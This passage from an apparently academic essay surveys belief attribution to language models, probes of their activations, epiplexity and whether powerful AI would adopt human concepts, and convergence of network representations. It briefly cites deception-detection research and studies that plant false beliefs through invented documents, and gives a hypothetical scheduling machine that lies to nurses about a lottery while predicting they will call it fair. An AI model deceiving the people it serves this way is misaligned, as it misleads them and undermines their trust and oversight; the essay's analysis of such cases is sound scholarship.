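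An engineer doesn't need a Martian's intellect to predict the model this way, because she can run a copy on the same text. Yet people who work with these models predict them by what they "know" and "want". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a programmer who decides that Google's model Gemini is confused because it thinks a project uses one software tool when it really uses another. She plans to name the right tool in the prompt, the text the model receives. Running a copy would show her what the model does with one prompt, but she wants to know which of countless possible changes would help. Belief talk helps her choose one, so it is more than a stopgap for observers who lack the lower-level facts.

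### Shanahan on the word "belief"

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) urged caution about saying that language models know or believe things. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then gets the same answer from BOT, a question-answering system built on a language model, and might say that both Bob and BOT knew. Shanahan thought this was harmless as shorthand, like saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. Nobody takes such talk literally enough to tell a mail server to try harder, but people are tempted to take it literally when a chatbot is fluent.

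He argued that a model without any surrounding system only predicts which words follow which. Predicting "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is. If the two were the same, predicting "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" would amount to knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. BOT also cannot check its words against the world.

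Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answered that a system's training task doesn't settle how the system performs it. Evolution favored ancestors who left many descendants, and people came to track the truth partly because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A network trained to predict text might also come to distinguish true sentences from false ones because doing so helps it predict.

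Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, wrote that readers had wrongly taken him to be saying that these systems are "just" next-word predictors. He was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. In his view, the word was originally used for creatures that find something out and then change what they do. A chatbot does more than a model on its own, which is passive, but a simple chatbot can't go and look when someone asks whether the pot over there is full. Shanahan therefore thought the word needs less caution as systems gain abilities such as taking in images, retrieving web pages, running code or controlling a robot.

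The systems have changed since 2022, as has Shanahan's wording. Programmers now routinely use agents that write code, run it and rewrite it when it fails, which is a modest way of checking their output against the world. Shanahan's scale resembles Dennett's example of a thermostat that gradually acquires more connections to the world. However, Shanahan was grading contact with the world and Dennett was grading predictability, so a chatbot that only handles text might be easy to predict by attributing beliefs to it and still rank low on Shanahan's scale.

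### Testing belief as a tool for prediction

Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define belief much as Dennett did, by how well attributing beliefs to a system predicts what it does. They were studying deception, which nobody can describe without mentioning what the deceiver believes. They chose this definition over one like Fodor's partly because it is more liberal. An explicit internal representation might be enough for belief, but they don't require one. They also accept some indeterminacy. If a man says he left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in his coat.

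If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, but nobody knows what desires to assume in a language model. Smith and colleagues add that a chatbot's only actions are its words, so there is no other behavior to compare them with.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps with prediction. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and predicting which of two groups in a survey experiment would have the higher average. They asked 16 questions about each case, including one request for a probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

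They supposed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no question *j*,

log-odds of "yes" = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ stay the same for every case in an area. Because *b*ⱼ has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without such limits the test would be empty, since one number with enough decimal places can encode any set of answers, much as a long enough list can "find" a chess game in a warm rock.

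Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the held-back answers. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. For weaker models, the predictions were much worse.

This is about the most direct evidence so far that a belief can be a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Someone who has recorded a few of a capable model's answers can work out *z* from them and then needs fewer bits to record the rest, though Smolin and Wilder didn't count the bits. The formulas for one area need only about 44 fixed numbers for all 8,000 answers. The tasks were narrow, though. Each concerned a single yes-or-no fact, and none involved a long series of actions.

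The experiment also tested whether wording matters. A bet that wins four points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the probability is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. A model should make the same decisions if it is told to say "yes" above 20%, or that missing a werewolf is four times as bad as a false accusation. The strongest models used nearly the same threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher probability before betting. Their answers still rose and fell with *z*, so they had something like a degree of belief, but predicting their decisions also required knowing how the question was worded.

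### Looking for beliefs inside the network

None of this would satisfy Block, because his lookup table could also give consistent answers. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers have a special reason to look inside language models. An economist can offer someone a bet to find out how likely they think it is to rain, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can access all of its activations.

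The usual instrument is a probe, a small program that takes in activations and sorts sentences into true and false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for saying that a probe has found something like belief, all of them matters of degree:

- Accuracy: what the probe finds should mostly match the facts on subjects where the model ought to know them.
- Coherence: rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result, and a sentence and its negation shouldn't both come out true.
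- Uniformity: the same method should work for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces text.

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that it has found a model's beliefs. One probe classified over 80% of common facts correctly, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to 40–60%, roughly chance. It had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher can alter the model's activations. If the model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day, but recommends a newspaper after the researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, it was probably using that representation.

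These conditions fall between Fodor's view and Dennett's. They require something inside the network, but Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include uniformity for the interpreter's convenience. If a network tracked truth differently for each subject, they would find it less helpful to speak of beliefs, though the network's behavior could still meet Dennett's criterion.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more ambitious program, which is to identify a system's whole attitudes, such as beliefs and goals. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether a system represents a war as something that has happened or as a goal. Chalmers's ideal is a "thought log", a running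 list of a system's goals and judgments. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers took the problem from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes and wants. Engineers know nearly that much about a network, though nobody will ever know that much about a person. Even so, he found current methods very limited. For example, researchers have edited a network so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises visitors to fly there. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited network doesn't continue with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would normally be able to complete the sentence that way.

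### Whether a belief read from the activations predicts behavior

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared a probe's results with what models did next. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible "aether" carries light. They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled its results so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then attributed a claim to the model, asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it backed down.

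Training on 300 in-character answers per character produced very convincing performances, but it moved the characters' false beliefs only 0.05 toward the true end of the scale. The models defended 14% of those beliefs, compared with 65% of the claims that were both true and acceptable to the character. A more thorough kind of character training moved the false beliefs by 0.12 and raised the share defended to 62%.

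The probe's scores also helped predict which claims a model would defend. The persona models defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. This is a real but weak pattern. The average correlation was 0.21, so the scores account for only about 4% of the variation. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be detecting how plausible a statement sounds.

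Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied choices of action. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a small maze described in text, picking up a key to open a door. Over 200 runs it made 3,194 decisions. Probes estimated where the model "believed" it was and whether it had the key, and the researchers used its moves to estimate how much it valued each position. They then calculated

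gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the actual move,

averaging over the positions that the probe considered possible. The mean gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason in writing first.

The model may have learned to act on its beliefs, but the estimated beliefs also became vaguer. The probe placed the model within one step of its true position 95.5% of the time before the reasoning and 60.8% of the time afterward. When a belief is spread over many positions, the moves tend to differ less in expected value, so some of the improvement may result from the vaguer estimates. The estimates of value were also poor. Before the reasoning, they predicted 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Because the researchers inferred the values from the model's moves, they faced Armstrong and Mindermann's problem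 of telling an odd goal from a failure to pursue a sensible one.

In three individual cases, which are easier to interpret, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Folk psychology can describe people doing this, but it would have predicted a different move.

Altering the activations has given mixed results. When Okcu and colleagues pushed them toward a chosen move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random change of the same size. Adding a sentence to its written reasoning worked far better. But *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the representation of a belief the model had not acted on changed its decision in the intended direction significantly more often than chance. Some experiments therefore give evidence that models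 use beliefs found in their activations, but there is no general method for predicting what a model will do from those beliefs.

### Which beliefs survive a change of prompt

Belief attributions are most reliable for facts repeated often in the training texts. When Llama plays Darwin, its words change much more than its representation of the truth, and it soon drops most of Darwin's errors. Someone who assumes that it "really" accepts modern physics will usually predict correctly what it says under pressure.

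Attributions that depend on the prompt are more fragile. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. In more obviously fictional scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Google's model again. They concluded that some prompts change what a model believes while others only make it role-play, and that it can be hard to tell which has happened.

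A woman told a different name at the start of a conversation would not forget her own, because she has a lifetime of evidence about it. Gemini has little evidence about its name besides its training and the prompt. Dennett's rule was to attribute the beliefs that a system's experience supports, so we should expect some of this instability from a believer with very little experience of itself.

Beliefs that come from the prompt also give way more easily in an argument than beliefs instilled by training on documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares two methods of instilling a false fact. The first trains a separate model for each fact on 10,000 invented documents that assume it is true. The second trains a model to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. The second method worked better than telling an ordinary model the fact, but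 the resulting belief was weaker under repeated challenge than one instilled by the first. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), an earlier study of training on invented documents, whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the fact directly mattered more than whether they looked realistic. Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge of the world remain brittle even after such training.

A prediction can also fail because it is about a model in general rather than the model in a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model happened to write. The question of what a model believes about the player may therefore have no precise answer until someone specifies the conversation. Chalmers takes a similar view in *What We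 Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributing "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to particular conversations. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief exactly as Dennett's side defines a belief, but without claiming that the definition captures what belief is.

### What has happened to Churchland's prediction

The lower-level description of a language model is complete, but it hasn't displaced folk psychology. This is evidence against the idea that people speak of beliefs only because they can't see inside one another's heads. It is weaker evidence against Churchland, who expected a better theory to replace folk psychology, because a list of billions of weights, which in Dennett's terms is the bit map, is not a theory. To replace belief, researchers would need a short account that predicts, without mentioning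 beliefs, what a model will do across many prompts, and they don't yet have one that works as widely as belief does.

Chalmers considered the objection that engineers could explain everything a model does without mentioning attitudes. He granted that an explanation in terms of algorithms would often predict better, but he thought it might be too hard for people to follow, and that it could miss generalizations and leave out the system's reasons. Nozick would have pointed out that the difficulty of following an explanation is a fact about people. The point about missed generalizations is stronger, because *z* links answers to differently worded questions regardless of who is observing the model.

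Some findings do favor Churchland. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that networks represent truth differently in affirmative and negative sentences, even on closely related subjects. In experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, the direction in the activations that best separates true from false rotated by about 66 degrees on average after thorough character training. "Belief" may therefore turn out to cover several different internal states. Chalmers expects researchers to refine the old categories or invent new ones, which would revise folk psychology and perhaps eventually replace parts of it.

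So far, researchers have had more success attributing beliefs to language models than attributing desires to them. Smolin and Wilder could estimate a model's degree of belief from a few answers because their questions specified what was at stake. Outside such experiments, a programmer predicting what an agent will do next also has to guess its goals, and Chalmers found no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

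## 2023–2026: whether a more powerful reasoner would still need human-level concepts

Dennett's case for high-level patterns rests largely on the computation they save, as when someone tracks a glider in the Game of Life instead of every cell. Engineers have the full lower-level description of a language model and still talk about its beliefs, but they are limited by what a human brain can compute. A machine with vastly more computing power might have as little use for beliefs and persons as Nozick's Martians did.

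The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual work that people can. Physicists calculate a cannonball's path with classical mechanics because quantum mechanics would take far longer, and inventing new concepts takes work too. According to the essay, this extra time and work matter less the more advanced a system is. But better concepts can also make problems much easier. So a machine could drop our concepts because it no longer needed a shortcut, or because it had found a better one.

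### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a quantity that helps with the first possibility. They consider only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps, *T*. Each program assigns a probability to every dataset that some source *X* might produce. The best program, *P*\*, is the one that minimizes

|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))],

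where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and E[…] is an average over the datasets the source produces. This is the two-part description length with a time limit added. Finzi and colleagues then give each part a name:

*S*ₜ(*X*) = |*P*\*| is the epiplexity, and *H*ₜ(*X*) = E[log₂(1/*P*\*(*X*))] is the time-bounded entropy.

Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with a fixed amount of computing time can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random to that observer. Ladyman and Ross's measure, logical depth, counts the steps the shortest program takes, whereas epiplexity limits the number of steps and measures the length of the best program within that limit.

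Suppose an observer knows how a large Game of Life grid starts and wants to record how it looks many ticks later. With invented figures, the options might be these:

| Program | Its length (bits) | Bits left to record | Total | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every cell as a coin toss | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 | 10⁵ |
| Track gliders and other objects | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 10⁷ |
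| Apply the rule to every cell at every tick | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10¹² |

An observer limited to a million steps has to treat the grid as random, so the grid's epiplexity is only 100 bits. With a billion steps, the observer can use the catalog of objects, and the epiplexity is 20,000 bits. With ten trillion, simulating the grid is best, and the epiplexity drops to 1,000 bits. As computing power grows, an observer first has more to learn and then no longer needs most of it. Whether a powerful machine would need something like our concepts therefore depends partly on whether it has enough computing power for simulation to be the better method.

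The time limit also changes what counts as noise. By Dennett's criterion, a long enough output from a random-number generator contains a real pattern. Finzi and colleagues consider observers limited to polynomial time, which roughly means that their computing time doesn't grow too fast as the data get longer. They prove that for such observers the output of a cryptographically strong generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, so to these observers it is just noise. The amount of structure in a dataset therefore depends on the observer's time limit, although for any given limit the amount is a fact about the data.

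The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be one, but nobody has proved that there are any. The definition of epiplexity doesn't need them, but Finzi and colleagues also assume them when they prove that epiplexity can grow without limit. That proof guarantees growth only in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length and gives no examples. The evidence that real data contain much more structure than this comes from experiments.

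In these experiments, the program is a recipe for training a neural network, and the time limit covers both training and using it. Finzi and colleagues estimate the program's length from how training progresses. A quick version of the estimate adds up how far the network's error at each stage exceeds its final error, so a network that keeps improving for a long time counts as having learned a lot. The estimates are rough because a better kind of network might do the same job with a shorter program.

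### Learning the objects or running the rule

Finzi and colleagues use the Game of Life to explain emergence. An observer with enough time only needs to know the rule and can run it to predict the grid. A slower observer has to learn what kinds of objects there are, how fast each kind travels and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program. They call a system emergent if two observers need programs of about the same length to predict one tick, but the slower one needs a longer program to predict many ticks, and the gap keeps growing with the size of the grid. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

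Their evidence came from simpler worlds, each a single row of cells in which a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbors. Eight bits can specify any such rule. Under rule 54, a cell that is off turns on if either neighbor is on, and a cell that is on stays on only if both neighbors are off. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 ticks ahead. Under rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns, the networks soon predicted almost perfectly. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher than for the other two rules.

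In another experiment with rule 54, the networks had to predict 64 ticks ahead. Some predicted the last row directly from the first. Others, which Finzi and colleagues call looped, also had to produce the intermediate rows. The researchers tried networks of many sizes and counted the computation used to produce the intermediate rows.

With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shortest total description, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Past a certain point, the looped networks, which produced 16 rows, one for every four ticks, suddenly did better, and both the total length and the epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the direct networks had been learning more and more kinds of moving objects and collisions, while the looped networks had probably found the rule.

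Producing two, four or eight rows gave no advantage. The reason may be the number of arrangements that can determine a cell's state. After four ticks the state depends on nine cells, which have only 512 possible arrangements, but after eight ticks it depends on 17, which have 131,072.

This is a clean demonstration that more computing power can make higher-level patterns unnecessary. The evidence is indirect, however, because it consists of estimated program lengths, not gliders identified inside a network. The researchers also trained the looped networks on exact records of every cell's intermediate states, which a machine in the real world would not have.

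### How far a physical machine is from simulating people

Finzi and colleagues regard the drop in epiplexity as unusual, and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that a more capable learner can encode more about its environment. Published measurements of how language models improve with size allow a rough estimate of the rate. As long as computing power is the main constraint, epiplexity grows in proportion to about *T*^0.19, so a million times more computing would reveal about 14 times as much structure. For a fixed amount of text, epiplexity eventually levels off.

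A machine could in principle reach the drop by simulating the physics from which everything else follows, but Finzi and colleagues think this would take more computation than any physical observer could do. They estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 70B took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Using that many operations to simulate a liter of air would allow 400 for each of its 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A molecule of air collides with others several billion times a second, so even at one operation per collision, the simulation would cover less than a ten-millionth of a second. Predicting this way whether a woman will duck would require simulating her, the brick and the air between them for a second or so.

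A simulation is limited by how precisely its starting state can be measured, as well as by computing power. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in that measurement grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos whose solutions trace a butterfly shape. They had it predict so far ahead that an initial error would have grown about ten trillion times. Giving the model the starting state made almost no difference to its predictions, but it still learned the butterfly shape fairly well, and therefore learned which states were likely. A faster computer would not help an observer who can't measure the starting state more precisely, but a pattern that covers many possible starting states would still be useful.

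So any machine that deals with people, however powerful, will almost certainly need patterns well above the level of particles. This doesn't show that it would use our patterns, because epiplexity measures how much structure an observer learns, not what the structure is about. The best program limited to a billion steps might extend the best program limited to a million, or the two might have little in common.

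*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that the answer depends on the type of concept. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter several times, and according to the essay, a powerful system will probably replace ours. By contrast, people's idea of a dog has hardly changed. There may be no better way to predict what people count as a dog than to use the features people use. This is plausible, but it assumes the system already has a reason to sort things as we do.

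### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

Chess offers some evidence about whether a much stronger but still limited reasoner would use human concepts. A short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, without any concept of a safe king or an active rook, but no computer has time to run it. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's network contains tens of millions of numbers, which it learned by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many human chess concepts from that network, although it was not trained on human games.

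Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, such that

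*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activations along the preferred line and a rejected one. Multiplying the activations by the weights and adding up gives a score. If the score is consistently higher along the preferred line, whatever it measures may be part of the reason for the choice. They called each such *v* a concept.

Most of these concepts were either familiar or useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the examples they report, the earlier version improved much more after this training than after training on random positions. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, keeping only those that AlphaZero's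 own games expressed better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the study, give the numbers of correct answers, counting an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

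| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop farther, provoking the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which would let AlphaZero trade its queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. Another grandmaster failed to learn a concept that involved gaining space instead of winning back a pawn.

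The results suggest that people can learn some concepts that only a machine had, so a gap between its concepts and ours needn't be permanent. The study was small, though, and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. And because they discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another network, we can't infer from their results what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

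AlphaZero's new concepts combined things chess players already recognize, such as space, active pieces and weak pawns, but gave less weight to the value of the pieces and sometimes to the king's safety. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a machine's concepts, but the machine may still not judge as we do, because two players can consider all the same factors and reach different verdicts.

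Schut and colleagues think the difference comes partly from what AlphaZero was trained to do. It chooses moves as if its opponent plays as well as it does, and its training doesn't reward finishing a game quickly. Grandmasters get tired and play other people, so they often simplify a winning position, or complicate a drawn one in the hope that their opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero doesn't need to know what a tired person finds confusing, though a machine that had to work with people would.

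### Predicting what people call fair

Suppose a hospital uses a machine to assign nurses' shifts, and the machine has to predict who will complain, swap shifts or resign. If enough nurses call a schedule unfair, they will go to their union, and what happens next will depend much more on their calling it unfair than on which shifts started the argument. A machine that ignored the nurses' idea of fairness would get this wrong, however much computing power it had, because that idea is one of the causes of what the nurses do.

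Finzi and colleagues give a further reason to expect predictors to learn about such hidden causes. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. In one experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols using a table of probabilities that one symbol would follow another. The researchers hid part of the table from a network, which learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence so far. The program that generated the sequences did no such estimation. By the same reasoning, a machine that predicts what nurses will say may have to work out what they think, even if nobody writes it down.

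But the machine could do this with finer patterns. It might keep a separate model of each of its 60 nurses, learning that Amina minds losing weekends and Joel minds being asked last. Such models could predict complaints better than any general idea of fairness, just as Brown's complicated pattern did better than Jones's stripes. A general idea would still help when a new nurse arrived and the machine had no record of her. But the most useful general idea might be one of what people of her age and seniority complain about, and it might group unfair schedules with merely inconvenient ones. Someone might be able to work out the nurses' own concept from the machine's models, as the theorem about natural latents allows in some cases, but the machine would not need to.

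The machine could predict perfectly how the nurses will use the word "fair" without tracking fairness. Suppose it gives Amina every Christmas shift, tells her that a lottery decided it, and correctly predicts that she and the others will call this fair. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* mentions a relevant distinction between a "direct translator" and a "human simulator". Asked whether the schedule is fair, a direct translator would answer from what the machine itself knows, including that there was no lottery, while a human simulator would answer as a person would. When the nurses know how the machine assigned the shifts and judge well, the two give the same answers, so checking the machine's answers in those cases wouldn't reveal which it was.

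One remedy is to have the machine predict what the nurses would say if they knew everything relevant. A good enough model of them could do this, and the prediction would expose the false lottery. This remedy resembles Railton's proposal that what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed Lonnie would want for himself. But suppose the part-time nurses have always had the worst shifts, and everyone, including them, thinks this is normal. They might still call it fair after learning all the facts, and change their minds only after a year on full-time shifts or a long argument with someone from another hospital. More computing power would help the machine predict what they would say in each of these situations, but it wouldn't determine which of their answers the machine should use.

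## 2024–2026: human concepts in trained networks and their effect on behavior

Researchers can partly test arguments about what a powerful machine would represent by studying existing networks. If the world pushes capable systems toward the same concepts, networks trained separately on different kinds of data should become more alike as they improve.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two kinds of shadow, and a network trained on either may end up modeling the reality that produced them.

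Nobody can compare two networks number by number, because a given position in one has no fixed relation to any position in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compared which things each network treats as similar. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and recorded the list of numbers (the representation) that each produced. For every picture they found the ten other pictures with the closest representations, and for its caption the ten closest captions. The score is the share of these neighbors that match, averaged over all *n* pairs:

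score = (1/*n*) × Σ (number of matching neighbors of pair *i*)/10.

With 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The highest score for a vision model and a language model was about 0.16, so fewer than two neighbors in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or a sign of major differences. The trend was more impressive, because the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbors matched those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

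Huh and colleagues suggested that a network with many tasks has fewer ways to succeed at all of them, that bigger networks are likelier to find the best way, and that training favors simple solutions. They also worked out an idealized case. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, *a* and *b*, occurred close together. Training pushes such a network to make the similarity of *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

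log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Suppose dogs and leashes each appear in 1% of scenes. By chance they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes. If they actually do so in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If every event produced exactly one picture and exactly one phrase, dogs and leashes would go together equally often in pictures and in text, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarity.

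Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real pictures and phrases don't correspond one to one. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and it is hard to see how any photograph could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The mathematical argument therefore works much better for concepts of visible things, such as dogs, than for abstract concepts, such as rights.

### Corrections and larger tests

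Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some measures of similarity go up simply because the networks are bigger. When each representation contains many numbers and there are few pictures, even unrelated representations look somewhat alike on measures that use all the similarities at once. Deeper networks also have more chances of a lucky match, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the pictures, finding the best match each time, and counting as zero any score that shuffled captions could easily reach.

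They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbor score. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how near they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbors. The researchers connected all the items in each network's representation using links with the shortest possible total length, then compared which links two networks shared. More capable models generally shared more links. When the researchers also required linked items to be the same distance apart in both networks, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

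A much bigger problem for the hypothesis is that 1,024 pictures aren't many. If a collection contains only a few cars, they will be the nearest neighbors of any other car in both networks, even if the networks represent cars very differently. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the number of neighbors at ten but enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures and captions. The score for a vision model paired with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so much higher scores were still possible.

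Vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In a collection of millions of pictures, a vision model's nearest neighbor to a photograph of a car may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car, seen from any angle. Both are sensible matches. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighborhood to 1% of the collection, whatever its size, the score for overlap between the two models' neighbors stayed steady as the collection grew.

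Captions leave things out, but this only partly explains why vision and language models agree less than vision models do with each other. Koepke and colleagues used another AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labeled photographs, and agreement stopped improving between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between vision models.

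Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the newest no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the Wikipedia captions were too short and noisy. With careful human-written captions, the correlation between 21 language models' scores on a general knowledge test and their agreement with a vision model was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. The agreement itself was just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. This is a good defense of the trend, but it doesn't answer the objection about detail, because Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs.

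*From Plato to Aristotle* suggests that these studies reach conflicting conclusions because they use different criteria of agreement, which seems right. How much agreement is enough depends on what it is needed for. A system that had our broad category of persons would classify a healthy adult as we do, but whether it would agree with us about an embryo or a patient who can't communicate may depend on the details of its category.

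*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores can't settle what a representation is about. Suppose some state of a network occurs when there is a horse, and also when there is a cow on a dark night. The state may stand for horses and be wrong about the cows, or it may stand, correctly, for "horse, or cow on a dark night". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Two networks whose states occur on exactly the same occasions will match perfectly either way. Deciding between the two readings would take a standard of the kind Haugeland described, which comparing networks can't supply.

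### Odd-one-out judgments and AligNet

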